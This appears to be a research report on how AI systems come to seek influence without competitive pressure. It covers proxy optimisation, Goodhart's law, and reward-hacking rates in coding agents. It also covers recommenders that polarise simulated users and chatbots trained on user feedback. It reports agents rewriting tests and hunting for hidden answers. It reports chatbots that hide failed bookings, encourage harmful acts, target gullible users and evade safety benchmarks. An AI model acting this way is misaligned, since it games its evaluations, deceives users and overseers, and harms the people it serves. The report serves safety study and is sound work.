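# Influence-seeking and greedy optimisation in advanced AI systems: causes other than competitive pressure

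## Background: where the idea comes from and what the terms mean

In AI safety research, influence-seeking means behaviour that tends to preserve or expand a system's own influence. Influence is the degree to which a system, or a pattern inside it, changes what would otherwise have happened. A thermostat has a little influence, over the temperature of one room, while a program that decides which loan applications a bank accepts has much more. Both can have this influence without seeking it. Researchers worry that AI systems built to optimise some objective could gain influence over people, institutions and their own training without anyone planning it, and that people could then find it hard to take back.

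The familiar explanation for how this might happen is that competition leads companies and states to hand decisions to AI, because their rivals will otherwise overtake them. Researchers have also described mechanisms that do not depend on rivalry, and the usual starting point is a short 2019 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The essay takes for granted four ideas from machine learning.

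A model's *policy* is the rule that determines what it does given what it observes. This rule is implicit in the numbers that make up a neural network, often billions of them, and engineers learn about it mostly by watching how the model behaves.

In *training by reward*, or reinforcement learning, the model tries something, a scoring procedure returns a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the network to make whatever led to high scores more likely. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a circuit that makes a machine grab trash whenever trash appears near the centre of its view. If grabbing trash brings reward, training strengthens that circuit, even if the circuit doesn't represent reward.

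A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what people want. No one can score "good software" directly, so a coding agent might earn reward for each test it passes, plus a rating from a second model. If some of the tests are wrong, an agent that passes those too will score higher than one that only writes correct code.

*Selection* is any process that keeps, copies or strengthens some variants and drops others according to their effects. Reward training is selection among patterns inside one network. A developer who trains five models and releases the one with the best test results is also selecting, but among whole models and more slowly.

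### Christiano's essay

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes, in two parts, how AI could cause a catastrophe when it is already in wide use. Christiano thought this more likely than the stock picture, in which a malicious machine takes its makers by surprise. Both parts assume that nobody has solved intent alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their makers want.

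Part I of Christiano's "What Failure Looks Like" argues that trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure over short periods. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, or can build a predictive model of Bob and search it for actions that produce the vote. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether Alice deserves his vote can't use these methods, because they cannot tell from short-term results whether the help was any good. Christiano gives other examples of this contrast, such as reducing reported crimes versus preventing crime, and increasing wealth on paper versus increasing effective control over resources. The measurable goal is already easier to pursue, and machine learning widens the gap because it can try far more strategies than any person or organisation could.

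Society then comes to pursue proxies. Law enforcement drives down complaints, eventually by hiding its failures and suppressing the complaints themselves. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies while their advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money has had an effect. People notice some of this, and for a while they improve the proxies and forbid particular abuses. Christiano expects this repair work to outgrow human reasoning, so that it too passes to methods shaped by trial and error. People may well be getting richer throughout, but they gradually lose the ability to steer society, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper".

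This is a story without data, and Christiano says that none of its concerns are new. The claim most open to challenge is that measurable goals win out. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, disputed it in the discussion under his *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* (2021). Ngo argued that an organisation that maximises revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that maximises sustainable revenue growth, so organisations suffer for fixating on the number that is easy to measure. Christiano replied that long-run survival and long-run earnings are also easy to measure, and that firms benefit from the continuity between these goals and their short-term versions.

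Ngo's second objection is harder to answer. Some feedback is too hard to collect in the many thousands of examples that training needs, but people can still use it to judge whether a deployed system is doing a good job. If developers train only on feedback that is easier to collect, the rest remains a reliable check. Christiano accepted the distinction but expected the gap between the two kinds of feedback to be small. He thought developers could plausibly collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans, and would in any case look for training methods that do well on the harder-to-collect feedback. He put the odds that long-run results would be too hard to collect for training at about even.

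Ngo and Christiano also disagreed about what sort of machine Part I describes. Ngo had read it as a warning about narrow systems that are not agents, meaning that they do not choose actions for their consequences in view of some goal. On that reading the story looks implausible, because a police system would need a deliberate plan to hide its failures from every survey against human opposition. Christiano replied that he had not intended to distinguish narrow systems from agents. The systems may understand perfectly well what they are doing, but their developers work by trial and error, choosing systems by their results because they cannot see how the systems work. According to the comment *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT “narrow” …*, whose writer had made the same mistake as Ngo, the two parts differ in what the systems learn to pursue, which is high scores in Part I and influence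 in Part II. Ngo later stopped fully endorsing the original criticism. Part I therefore gives little support to the idea that simple optimisers without goals could take control of a society, and that idea needs separate arguments.

Part II of the essay is about patterns that "want to seek and expand their own influence". Christiano calls them greedy, and gives organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth as examples. Unless something stops it, a pattern that expands its influence will account for more and more of what a large system does. Christiano expects machine learning to find such policies and expects them to be hard to remove. The essay ends by describing a sudden breakdown in which many automated systems fail together.

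### Optimization daemons

Christiano presents Part II as an instance of an older idea, the "optimization daemon". According to LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, Wei Dai raised a similar idea in an online thread in December 2003, and an article on the reference site Arbital set out the term, probably in 2016.

Arbital's *Optimization daemons* begins with evolution. Natural selection optimised DNA for reproduction, and in one lineage it optimised hard enough to produce brains, which are themselves optimisers. At first, brains pursued goals that tracked reproduction well, so selection favoured them. Then humans began to share what they had learned, their abilities grew quickly, and their goals stopped tracking reproduction reliably. The article calls an optimiser that forms inside another optimising process a daemon, so humans are daemons of natural selection. The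 fear for AI is that heavily optimising a component could likewise turn it into an optimiser with its own goal.

About ten years ago, according to Arbital, the optimisation in all existing systems seemed too weak for this to happen. That judgement does not carry over to present systems. Researchers now mostly use the term "mesa-optimizer", for which LessWrong gives *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger and colleagues, as the main reference.

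A daemon differs slightly from a greedy pattern. A daemon is an optimiser that can have any goal. A greedy pattern must expand its own influence, but it doesn't have to be a single mind and can be spread across an economy of interacting firms and programs.

### Two meanings of "greedy"

Computer scientists use "greedy" in a different sense. The dictionary entry *greedy algorithm* (Black, 2005) defines it as an algorithm that "always takes the best immediate, or local, solution". This sometimes finds the best overall answer, but not always. For example, India once had coins of 5, 10, 20 and 25 paise. To make 40 paise from as few coins as possible, a greedy algorithm takes the largest coin that fits at each step, so it uses a 25, a 10 and a 5 when two 20s would be enough. The algorithm is short-sighted, but this does not gain it any influence.

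Expansion is also possible without short-sightedness. On its *Corporate governance* page, Amazon tells shareholders that it will invest for long-term leadership rather than short-term profit, and that it intends to extend that leadership. A company's message to its owners is weak evidence of how it behaves, but the strategy makes sense. A greedy algorithm could not follow it, because it requires giving up a gain now for a larger position later.

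The two meanings of "greedy" sometimes describe the same thing. Wentworth's *Demons in Imperfect Search* (2020) discusses gene variants that bias inheritance in their own favour. One that skews births towards males can spread through a population until the species dies out, and the gene with it. A reader who doubted this later found that it can work when the gene is on the Y chromosome. Such a gene is greedy in both senses, because it expands its influence and its immediate advantage leads to its own extinction. In this report, "greedy" has Christiano's meaning in the phrase "greedy pattern" and the computer scientists' meaning in "greedy optimisation".

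### Sought, selected or handed over

Influence-seeking covers systems that pursue influence as a final aim and those that might pursue it only as a means to a further goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes one of the first kind, a "deployment influence seeker", whose final aim is to influence the work that AI does once it is in use, even if this means giving up reward. In a test from *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, developers credibly offer a model high reward for a harmful act. A model that seeks reward accepts, although it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency away, while a model that seeks influence declines and so avoids detection.

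Something can also gain influence through selection, without aiming to. Readers of Wentworth's essay recalled EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that developed its own rules of thumb. One rule listed itself as the creator of other useful rules and so received credit for their success. The program kept the rule because of this effect, though nothing in the rule represented influence or credit. *Tessellating Hills*, a follow-up to the essay, looked for self-perpetuating patterns in gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network, on a fairly simple mathematical function. Some readers objected that a self-reinforcing loop is not yet an optimiser. Wentworth took no position on how intelligent such patterns must be, and thought the process that produces them mattered more.

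Finally, people can give their influence to software. A manager who approves whatever it recommends has made it powerful, even if it has no goals and no one ever compared it with an alternative.

Few real cases are this clear-cut, though a bacterium comes close. Organisms are the first item in Christiano's list of greedy patterns, yet a bacterium has no conception of influence. Its lineage is common because its ancestors divided faster than others did. It could still be said to "seek" sugar, though not influence, in the sense used in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, which treats a motivation as a way of predicting behaviour from outside and makes no claim about the mechanism within.

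A growth-obsessed company gains influence in several ways at once. Its executives aim at growth, investors move their money to companies that grow, and customers come to depend on it. Patterns that no one intended may also develop inside the company. Wentworth describes managers who choose what makes them look good over what makes a profit, and who sometimes change how the company evaluates its managers, which makes it even easier to look good. It makes more sense to ask how the company gained a particular piece of influence than which type of thing the company is.

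Ngo and Christiano disagreed about whether a click-maximising recommender steers the future. Ngo described Facebook's news feed as doing so in a weak sense, towards political polarisation, without being an agent. Christiano thought it did so about as much as a toaster steers the world towards more toast. The feed picks items for their short-term effects, which happen to lead to polarisation, and a better feed of the same kind would not be any better at polarising people. The feed still has influence, since opinions would be different without it, but the company gave it that influence by letting it control the front page. Christiano considered A/B testing much closer to steering. In A/B testing, engineers show different versions to different groups of users and keep the version with the better result. He thought that doing this on a larger scale and over longer periods would push the world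 towards whatever the engineers were measuring.

Suppose a company plans to retire a chatbot but gives in when its users protest. The chatbot's survival is due to the users and is no evidence that the chatbot sought it. If the company then builds its next chatbot on the versions that users fought for, it selects for whatever made users so attached to them. A chatbot that encouraged the protest to avoid retirement would be pursuing influence outright. An observer who sees only that the chatbot is still running cannot tell these cases apart. That would take an experiment, such as testing whether the chatbot stops encouraging protests when it has good reason to believe they will make no difference.

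### Competitive pressure and the single developer

Competitive pressure pushes a developer, firm or state to adopt or empower AI because rivals that do so would otherwise overtake it. Christiano describes this pressure in Part I, writing that states which put on the brakes "will rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". But his argument does not depend on competition becoming fiercer. He explained to Ngo that the change is in how much easier measurable goals are to pursue.

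*Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) asks why people could not simply reverse the changes that Part I describes, and gives five reasons. One is competition. Each actor does better in the short term by using AI, so restraint works only if everyone agrees to it. The others are that people who profit from the systems lobby against regulation, that it may be unclear whether the outcome is bad while all the measured numbers are rising, that society may no longer function without the systems, and that the systems themselves may oppose attempts to fix the problem. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented that society's dependence on the systems and the systems' own opposition were the main reasons to expect a permanent loss of control, and that competition was less important.

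Competition is also blamed for problems that have other causes. To illustrate the competitive mechanism, Clarke describes a police chief who sees that a predictive algorithm produces perverse results but cannot drop it, because reported crime would rise and the chief's career would suffer. But the pressure on the chief comes from a target, not from a rival police force, and would be the same if there were only one police department in the world.

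The single-developer case is a thought experiment that helps to separate the causes by considering which mechanisms would still operate if advanced AI had only one developer, with no rivals at home or abroad. Christiano gives some reason to think that many would. He argues that if AI advanced very quickly, the basic problems would be essentially the same, only "occurring within an AI lab rather than across the world". The lone developer would still have to train on proxies and choose between policies by their results. Policies would still displace one another during training, since the thought experiment removes only the rivalry between developers. But a developer in no hurry could test for longer and give up some performance for safety, so the remaining mechanisms may be weaker than they would be in a race.

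Removing competitors could also make the problem worse. In Christiano's essay, influence-seeking patterns come to dominate a system "unless there is competition or a successful effort to suppress them". A corrupt official has to worry about colleagues who want the same post, and an AI company has a strong incentive to publicise a flaw in a competitor's product. A sole developer would have no competitor to expose its flaws, and would have to find and suppress such patterns without outside help.

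## Proxy objectives: when optimising a measure becomes controlling it

Even a developer without rivals would have to train on proxies, because most of what people care about is hard to measure. This problem is older than AI. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth points out that people care about health but count steps, and care about good research but count citations.

Goodhart's law describes what tends to go wrong when a measure is optimised. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it to control events. The better-known version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of the law.

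In the regressional form, selecting on a measure also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a coach who picks basketball players by height alone. The team will probably be better than one picked at random, but not as good as you would expect from the players' heights. In the extremal form, a measure that works in ordinary conditions fails at extreme values, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit.

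The causal form arises when acting on a measure breaks its link with the goal. If a teacher alters the marks in the register, the marks rise but the pupils learn nothing from it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this "metric manipulation". In the adversarial form, someone with other aims exploits the measure. In the usual example, which may be a legend, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

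### What happens as selection gets stronger

The regressional form is easy to calculate. Let V be the true value of something, E the error in measuring it, and M = V + E the measured score. Suppose that V and E are independent and that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone picks a case because it scored M = 4. Since V and E have the same distribution, their expected values given that score are equal. These must add up to M, so the expected V is M/2, which here is 2.

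On average, half of the score is luck, but a case that scores 6 still has an expected true value of 3, so selecting for higher scores continues to raise the expected true value. The gain is smaller when the measure is noisier. If the error had variance 3, for example, the expected V would be M/4. Anyone who knows the variances can correct for the effect, and *Embedded Agency* describes this as apparently the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat.

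The result changes if large errors are more common, as in a heavy-tailed distribution, where the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. As a rough illustration, if a fault in the example adds 20 points to the score of one case in 10,000, selecting every case that scores above 3 still works well. Few of these cases have the fault, and their average true value is about 1.7. But almost all cases that score above 10 have the fault, since an ordinary case has less than one chance in a trillion of scoring that high. Their average true value is about zero, the same as for a random pick.

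*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general results of this kind for selecting only the cases that measure above a threshold, as the threshold rises without limit. If the error is independent of the true value and its tail is heavy enough compared with that of the true value, the expected true value of the selected cases falls back to the average across all cases. "Catastrophic" in the title means only that selection achieves nothing in this case. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and the true value has no upper bound, the expected true value grows without limit.

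*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak law, under which over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong law, under which it harms that goal. Which law applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the goal and the discrepancy are independent, and adds a benign case in which optimisation remains useful.

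Kwa and colleagues also applied the mathematics to chatbots. Developers often train a chatbot on scores from a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate an answer, and add a penalty if the chatbot's behaviour changes too much. When the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, this penalty doesn't guarantee good results. A chatbot that very rarely produces an answer with an extremely high score can have a huge average reward while hardly differing from the original. In tests on one small and one medium-sized reward model, the scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one set was ambiguous. That is mildly reassuring, but the theorems guarantee good results only if the errors are also independent of true quality, and Kwa and colleagues concede that they probably aren't. Independence fails most obviously when the optimiser itself causes the errors.

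### From a poor measure to influence

In a hypothetical city, 1,000 crimes occur each year and victims report half of them, so the council sees 500 reports. It gives an AI system a budget to reduce the number of reports. Spending the money on patrols would cut crime by 10%, leaving 900 crimes and 450 reports. Spending it on making crimes harder to report, with longer forms and fewer open desks, would cut reports by 30%, to 350. A system that minimises reports would choose the second option, even though there would still be 1,000 crimes.

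The number of reports is the number of crimes multiplied by the share that victims report, so a 1% cut in either has the same effect on the score, and the optimiser's choice depends only on which is easier to cut. An optimiser gains control over whatever produces the measurement when that is easier than improving the thing measured. In this example, it has gained influence over what victims do and what the council knows, although its objective was only to lower the number of reports. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that can raise its ratings by changing its users.

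The easier method can also change over time. The first crimes may be easy to prevent and later ones much harder, so a system that starts by using patrols may later turn to the reporting forms instead. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found a similar pattern in AI coding agents, which typically began with an honest attempt and searched for the answer when that attempt stalled.

Reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing the task it was meant to capture, does not always increase an AI system's influence. A coding agent that copies the published fix for a bug earns its reward without doing the work, but it gains no control over the tests. An agent that rewrites the tests is also reward hacking, and it gains some control over how its work is measured.

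An accurate count of crimes would not fully solve the problem, because controlling people also reduces real crime. Commenting on Clarke's essay, Donald Hobson saw no sharp line between reducing crime through education programmes or cuts in lead pollution and reducing it by rewiring people's brains with nanotechnology. The number of crimes is itself a proxy for a society that people would want to live in.

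### When a proxy does not lead to influence

A weather model rewarded for predicting tomorrow's rain cannot make it rain. If it also cannot alter the rain gauge, it can score better only by forecasting better. So optimising a proxy can lead to influence over the measurer only if the optimiser has a causal route to the measurer.

Test results fit this. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), no agent hacked the task based on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, but the benchmark's checks flagged most runs on BFCL, a test of how well models call software functions. In 2025, the evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's o3 hacked 30.4% of runs on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) suggests that how much of the scoring function the model can see may partly explain the difference.

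Evaluators can't easily be sure that an agent has no route to the answers. Luo and colleagues repaired a coding task in which an agent had looked up the answer in the project's version history. Their first repair closed that route, but a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere on the machine, and the agent read it in one of seven new attempts. After they removed the copy, the agent didn't reach the answer in any later attempt. Gui tested agents in an environment that leaked no answers. Nearly every model still looked for them, in some cases by searching the whole disk, even though the search gained it nothing.

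Weak optimisation also protects against a model manipulating its proxy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues (2022) measured what happens when a model trains too long against a reward model. They did not expect it to manipulate the proxy, because their models were not powerful enough. They warned that later models might be, and that their results might then no longer hold. Current agents search for longer and know more about how people test them. According to *SpecBench* (2026), the gap between an agent's measured score and its real performance widens as the agent gets more steps.

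People can also correct a measure in time. Suppose the council surveys households, finds that there were 1,000 crimes but only 350 reports, and starts judging the system by the survey. If the same budget could change only 5% of the survey answers, manipulation would lower the count to 950 and patrols would lower it to 900, so the system would go back to patrols. The survey can be imperfect as long as it is harder to influence than crime, but the council must act while it still controls the survey.

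### Does correction eventually fail?

Christiano expects such corrections to work only until the repair work is itself done by trial and error. Trial and error needs a score, and in *What failure looks like* this score is also something easy to measure. The city council might set up an automated inspectorate and judge it by how closely the reports match the survey. The inspectorate could then improve its score by adjusting the survey. Christiano adds that large attempts at repair will eventually be opposed by the many systems whose scores they would lower.

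Correctors rely on measures, and increasingly on AI. Luo and colleagues used language models to judge whether other models had cheated. To check these judges, two of the researchers labelled 39 runs by hand as honest passes, reward hacking or other undeserved passes. They agreed on 31, and the judges matched them on all 31. This measure still depends on human judgement, but the sample is small, and the 8 runs on which the researchers disagreed had no agreed label to check the judges against.

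Although every corrector needs a measure, it doesn't follow that a system can easily influence all of those measures. A council could measure crime using a survey, hospital records and insurance claims, and a system hiding crime would have to falsify all three consistently. People can also check a random sample by hand even when they cannot follow the whole system. This is close to Ngo's point that feedback too resource-intensive to use in training can still reveal whether a system works. Christiano's conclusion also requires that people stop making such checks, or that systems become able to fool the people who make them. Both could happen, but neither follows from the use of proxies alone.

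### Whether to limit optimisation

If correction is unreliable, developers could instead optimise less. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers should limit how hard they optimise general-purpose AI. They begin by observing that training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, because data, computing power and the model's capacity are finite. The objective also never fully captures what the developers want.

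Maier and colleagues argue that the discrepancy between the objective and the true goal must have a thinner tail than the true goal to avoid the strong form of Goodhart's law. Nobody can verify this, because nobody can write the true goal down as a formula. They consider harmful over-optimisation a plausible default, since the discrepancy can grow along every dimension that the objective leaves out. Nobody can find in advance the point where optimisation becomes harmful either, so they want developers to stop training early or restrict the capacity of their models. They also argue that an over-optimised system would resist correction. That argument relies on instrumental convergence, which the philosopher David Thorstad and others do not accept as inevitable.

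The argument is weakest where it moves from not knowing the tail of a distribution to expecting a bad one. The theorems cover particular families of distributions, and nobody has shown that AI training involves the harmful ones. People can also recognise good work that they cannot define, so they may notice when more training makes the results worse. The proposed limit is also hard to apply. Without knowing where the breaking point is, developers cannot tell whether a given limit comes before it, and one who wanted to be certain would have to stop very early.

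Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, caution that stronger optimisation does not always reduce true performance. They prove that if a measure is never wrong by more than ε for any available option, the option with the highest score is at most 2ε worse than the best one. For example, if a measure is accurate to within 3 points, the best option's score is at most 3 points too low and the chosen option's score is at most 3 points too high. Because the chosen option scores at least as high as the best one, it is at most 6 points worse. Searching harder cannot raise this limit.

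But the measure has to be accurate for every option, including those that nobody has tried. The council in the example could estimate crime by doubling the number of reports. This gives the right answer in an ordinary year (500 reports, 1,000 crimes) and after more patrols (450 reports, 900 crimes). After the system has discouraged reporting, the estimate is 700 when there are 1,000 crimes. A council that tested the estimate on past years would have found no error. Sienicki and Sienicki point out more generally that an error which looks small on tested examples may be much larger for the options that optimisation finds. Their theorem is therefore much less reassuring when the optimiser can influence the measurer.

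### How often current models hack their rewards

Reward hacking is common in current models when a task allows it, but the rates vary widely. Luo and colleagues at Scale AI examined runs in which agents passed a task, and counted a run as reward hacking only if they had evidence that the agent knowingly used a shortcut that affected its grade. The table shows their results for SWEBench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks.

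| Model | Passed tasks compared | Share with confirmed reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The rates rose steeply and then fell. Luo and colleagues do not credit the fall to better alignment, because the test set-ups differed in whether agents could reach the internet or the version history, where most of the shortcuts were. Differences in which tasks each model passed do not fully explain the fall either, since Fable 5 had hacked 67% of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

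A model can cheat often on one test and rarely on another, so a single cheating rate means little without a description of the task. Fable 5 hacked 73% of the tasks in the table but only 1.5% on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. Claude Opus 4.5 had an exploit rate of 0% in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), where the highest rate was DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 13.9%. In *SpecBench*, however, Opus 4.5 hacked 84% of the time on Kernel-Bench, a set of tasks in writing fast code for graphics chips.

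*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Judges classified 57.1% of the submitted solutions as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, 20.8%. A prompt that stressed valid methods reduced the overall rate by only about 6 percentage points, and most of that reduction came from GPT-5.4. These figures measure what agents do when a shortcut is available, not how often shortcuts arise in real work.

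In Gui's tests, which did not include OpenAI's models, all the models except Claude Opus 4.8 tended to hunt for the answer. So training capable models on proxies does not inevitably produce this habit. In most of the documented hacks, the agents did not control the measurer but mainly found answers that someone had left accessible. Training on tasks that reward this may also teach broader misbehaviour, however.

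A model can still score lower because it cheats less. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer SWEBench Pro tasks than Fable 5, which had hacked 12 of those 13. A developer who chose between the two by counting passes would have picked the model that cheated more.

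## Systems that raise their score by changing people

Many AI systems get their scores from people, who click on posts or rate a chatbot's answers. Such a system can score higher by giving people more of what they want, or by changing what they want or believe so that they click more often or rate more generously.

### Tracing the routes to a score

Researchers use causal influence diagrams to find the ways a system can raise its score. A diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. A decision node stands for what the system chooses, a utility node for what its developers train it to maximise, and a chance node for anything else that matters, such as a user's opinion. An arrow into a decision node shows what the system knows when it chooses. Any other arrow shows that one node directly affects another.

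*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) includes such a diagram for a recommender that picks posts for a social media feed. The decision is which posts to show, and the utility is the number of clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because some are more appealing than others. They also affect the user's opinions, which affect clicks. The user's earlier opinions matter too, but the recommender cannot change those.

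A system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if controlling X is a means for it to gain utility. To check this, take the system's best decision and work out what it would earn if X had the value that some other decision would have given it, while the decision itself stays the same. If the expected utility is different, the incentive exists. (If several decisions are equally good, this must be true of all of them.)

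For example, a recommender might choose between showing a user ten calm posts and ten angry ones. Calm posts leave the user calm, and a calm user clicks on 3 of them. Angry posts make the user angry, and an angry user clicks on 5 of them, so the recommender does best with the angry posts. If the user somehow stayed calm, they would click on only 2 of the angry posts. The recommender therefore gets 3 more clicks on the same posts by making the user angry, which gives it an instrumental control incentive on the user's mood.

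Everitt and colleagues proved that the diagram alone, without any numbers, is enough to determine whether such an incentive is possible. In a diagram with a single decision, the incentive is possible for X if and only if a path along the arrows runs from the decision, through X, to a utility node. The recommender's diagram meets this condition because it has a path from posts to opinions to clicks. Choosing a whole policy can count as one decision, so the restriction to a single decision matters less than it may seem.

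The test leaves out things that affect a system's score but that the system can't influence. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who wants good test results and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so the lecturer has a control incentive on attendance. Illness among the students also affects attendance, but the decision doesn't affect illness, so the lecturer has no control incentive on it. The test also leaves out side effects. If angry posts also made people sleep badly, and sleep had no effect on clicks, the recommender would be harming people's sleep without any incentive to do so.

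A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. If angry and calm users clicked equally often, the path would remain, but the recommender would gain nothing from making anyone angry. Even a real incentive may have no effect on what a system does. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists several reasons, including too little data, too little training, and a learning process that settles on a merely adequate policy. The optimisation period also matters, since a recommender can't get someone addicted with one post. A feed that counts only the next click has little to gain from slowly changing its users, although an outer loop that selects among feeds by their long-run results can bring the incentive back.

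The diagrams are more useful for ruling incentives out. If a diagram has no path, the incentive can't exist, whatever the numbers are. This holds only if the diagram is correct. The diagrams also don't show how strong an incentive is.

### A recommender that polarised its users

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) tested whether a recommender would act on this incentive. They call it "user tampering" when a recommender manipulates users' opinions through its recommendations to increase long-term engagement. Tampering is "learnable" if the recommender could gain from it. The recommender "exploits" tampering if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make if recommendations did not affect users' preferences.

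In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the recommender showed each of five simulated users 30 posts in a row, choosing each post from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a reward for every click. The "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other sources. They designed the simulation so that posts from the opposing side gradually made users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. They based this effect on social media research in which exposure to opposing views sometimes increased polarisation.

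The recommender learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action. With left-wing users, it used roughly the first quarter of the posts to identify their preferences. In the second quarter, it showed mainly right-wing posts, although the users rarely clicked on them. It then spent the second half showing left-wing posts to users who had become more left-wing. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it followed the same patterns with users who had not appeared in training. The centrist's preferences did not respond to the recommendations, and the recommender showed posts that matched them.

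This can increase the total number of clicks. If the recommender shows the strong-left user only left-wing posts, and the user does not change, the expected total is 12 clicks. If eight right-wing posts are enough to bring the user to the 75% limit, those eight should get about one click, and the 22 left-wing posts that follow should get 16 or 17.

The recommender earned only slightly more than a simple alternative that Kasirzadeh and Evans tested, which chose at random for the first third of the posts and then kept to whichever source had done best. The alternative may have done well partly because its random choices polarised some users by chance. Even so, Q-learning learned the tampering policy every time they retrained it. This is good evidence that a capable learner will find a way to change people if one exists and raises its reward. But because the researchers built the polarising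 effect into the experiment, it doesn't show that real feeds polarise people like this.

### Rewarding predicted clicks instead

As a fix, Everitt and colleagues proposed training a separate model of the user's original preferences and rewarding the recommender for the clicks this model predicts instead of for real clicks. The user's changed opinions would then have no path to the utility node. In the example of the calm and angry posts, the model would predict 3 clicks for the calm posts and 2 for the angry ones, so the recommender would choose the calm posts. It might still affect its users' opinions, but doing so would not increase its reward.

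Kasirzadeh and Evans doubted that this would work well in practice. Someone might become interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the feed, and a recommender tied to an old model of that person would keep showing them too little political content. If developers update the model, they need a way to tell natural changes from changes that the recommender caused.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, including Everitt, 2022) raises a more basic objection, that the safety of the repair depends on where the user model comes from. Developers commonly train such models on records of past users' behaviour. Some of those users will have read angry posts, become angry and clicked more. A model trained on their records could predict 5 clicks for the angry posts, and the recommender would choose them even though nobody was rewarding it for real clicks.

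The original diagram is the same in both cases, so it cannot show the problem. Kenton and colleagues therefore ask whether the recommender's policy would change if people reacted differently to what they read. If the user model is built from past records, different reactions would produce different records, different predictions and eventually a different policy. The system as a whole, including the process that trains it, is then still adapting to how it influences people.

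This objection applies to the usual way of building the model, not to the repair itself. Everitt and colleagues had already warned that the model must predict what the original user would click on. They suggested training it to predict the clicks each post would get if a user saw it on its own. That would remove much of the effect of earlier posts, but developers would have to collect data specially for this, and the data would go out of date as people changed.

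### Language models and simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the same incentive in chatbots. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on ratings from users simulated by other language models. The table shows the four settings.

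| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the user |
| Help with a booking | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky act | The user going ahead and having a good experience | To leave out the dangers, so that more users went ahead |
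| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Only some of this involves changing people. A chatbot that agrees with a user's politics caters to an opinion the user already holds. In the advice setting, the chatbot raised its ratings by getting undecided users to do something harmful, which follows the diagram's path from decision to person to utility. However, Williams and colleagues describe this setting as unrealistic, because the simulated users enjoyed the harmful act and then rated the rest of the conversation higher.

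In the therapy setting, they also tested a mix of simulated users in which most gave sensible feedback. Some users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the rest were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage their harmful wishes, while it behaved well with everyone else. This makes random checks less reliable, because at that rate a sample of 50 conversations would have about a 36% chance of containing no gullible user.

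Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, but the harmful behaviour fell only slightly. The models scored better on public tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, so they looked safer than they were. Even without the safety data, the tests often failed to detect any change from before training, for example when only 2% of users were gullible.

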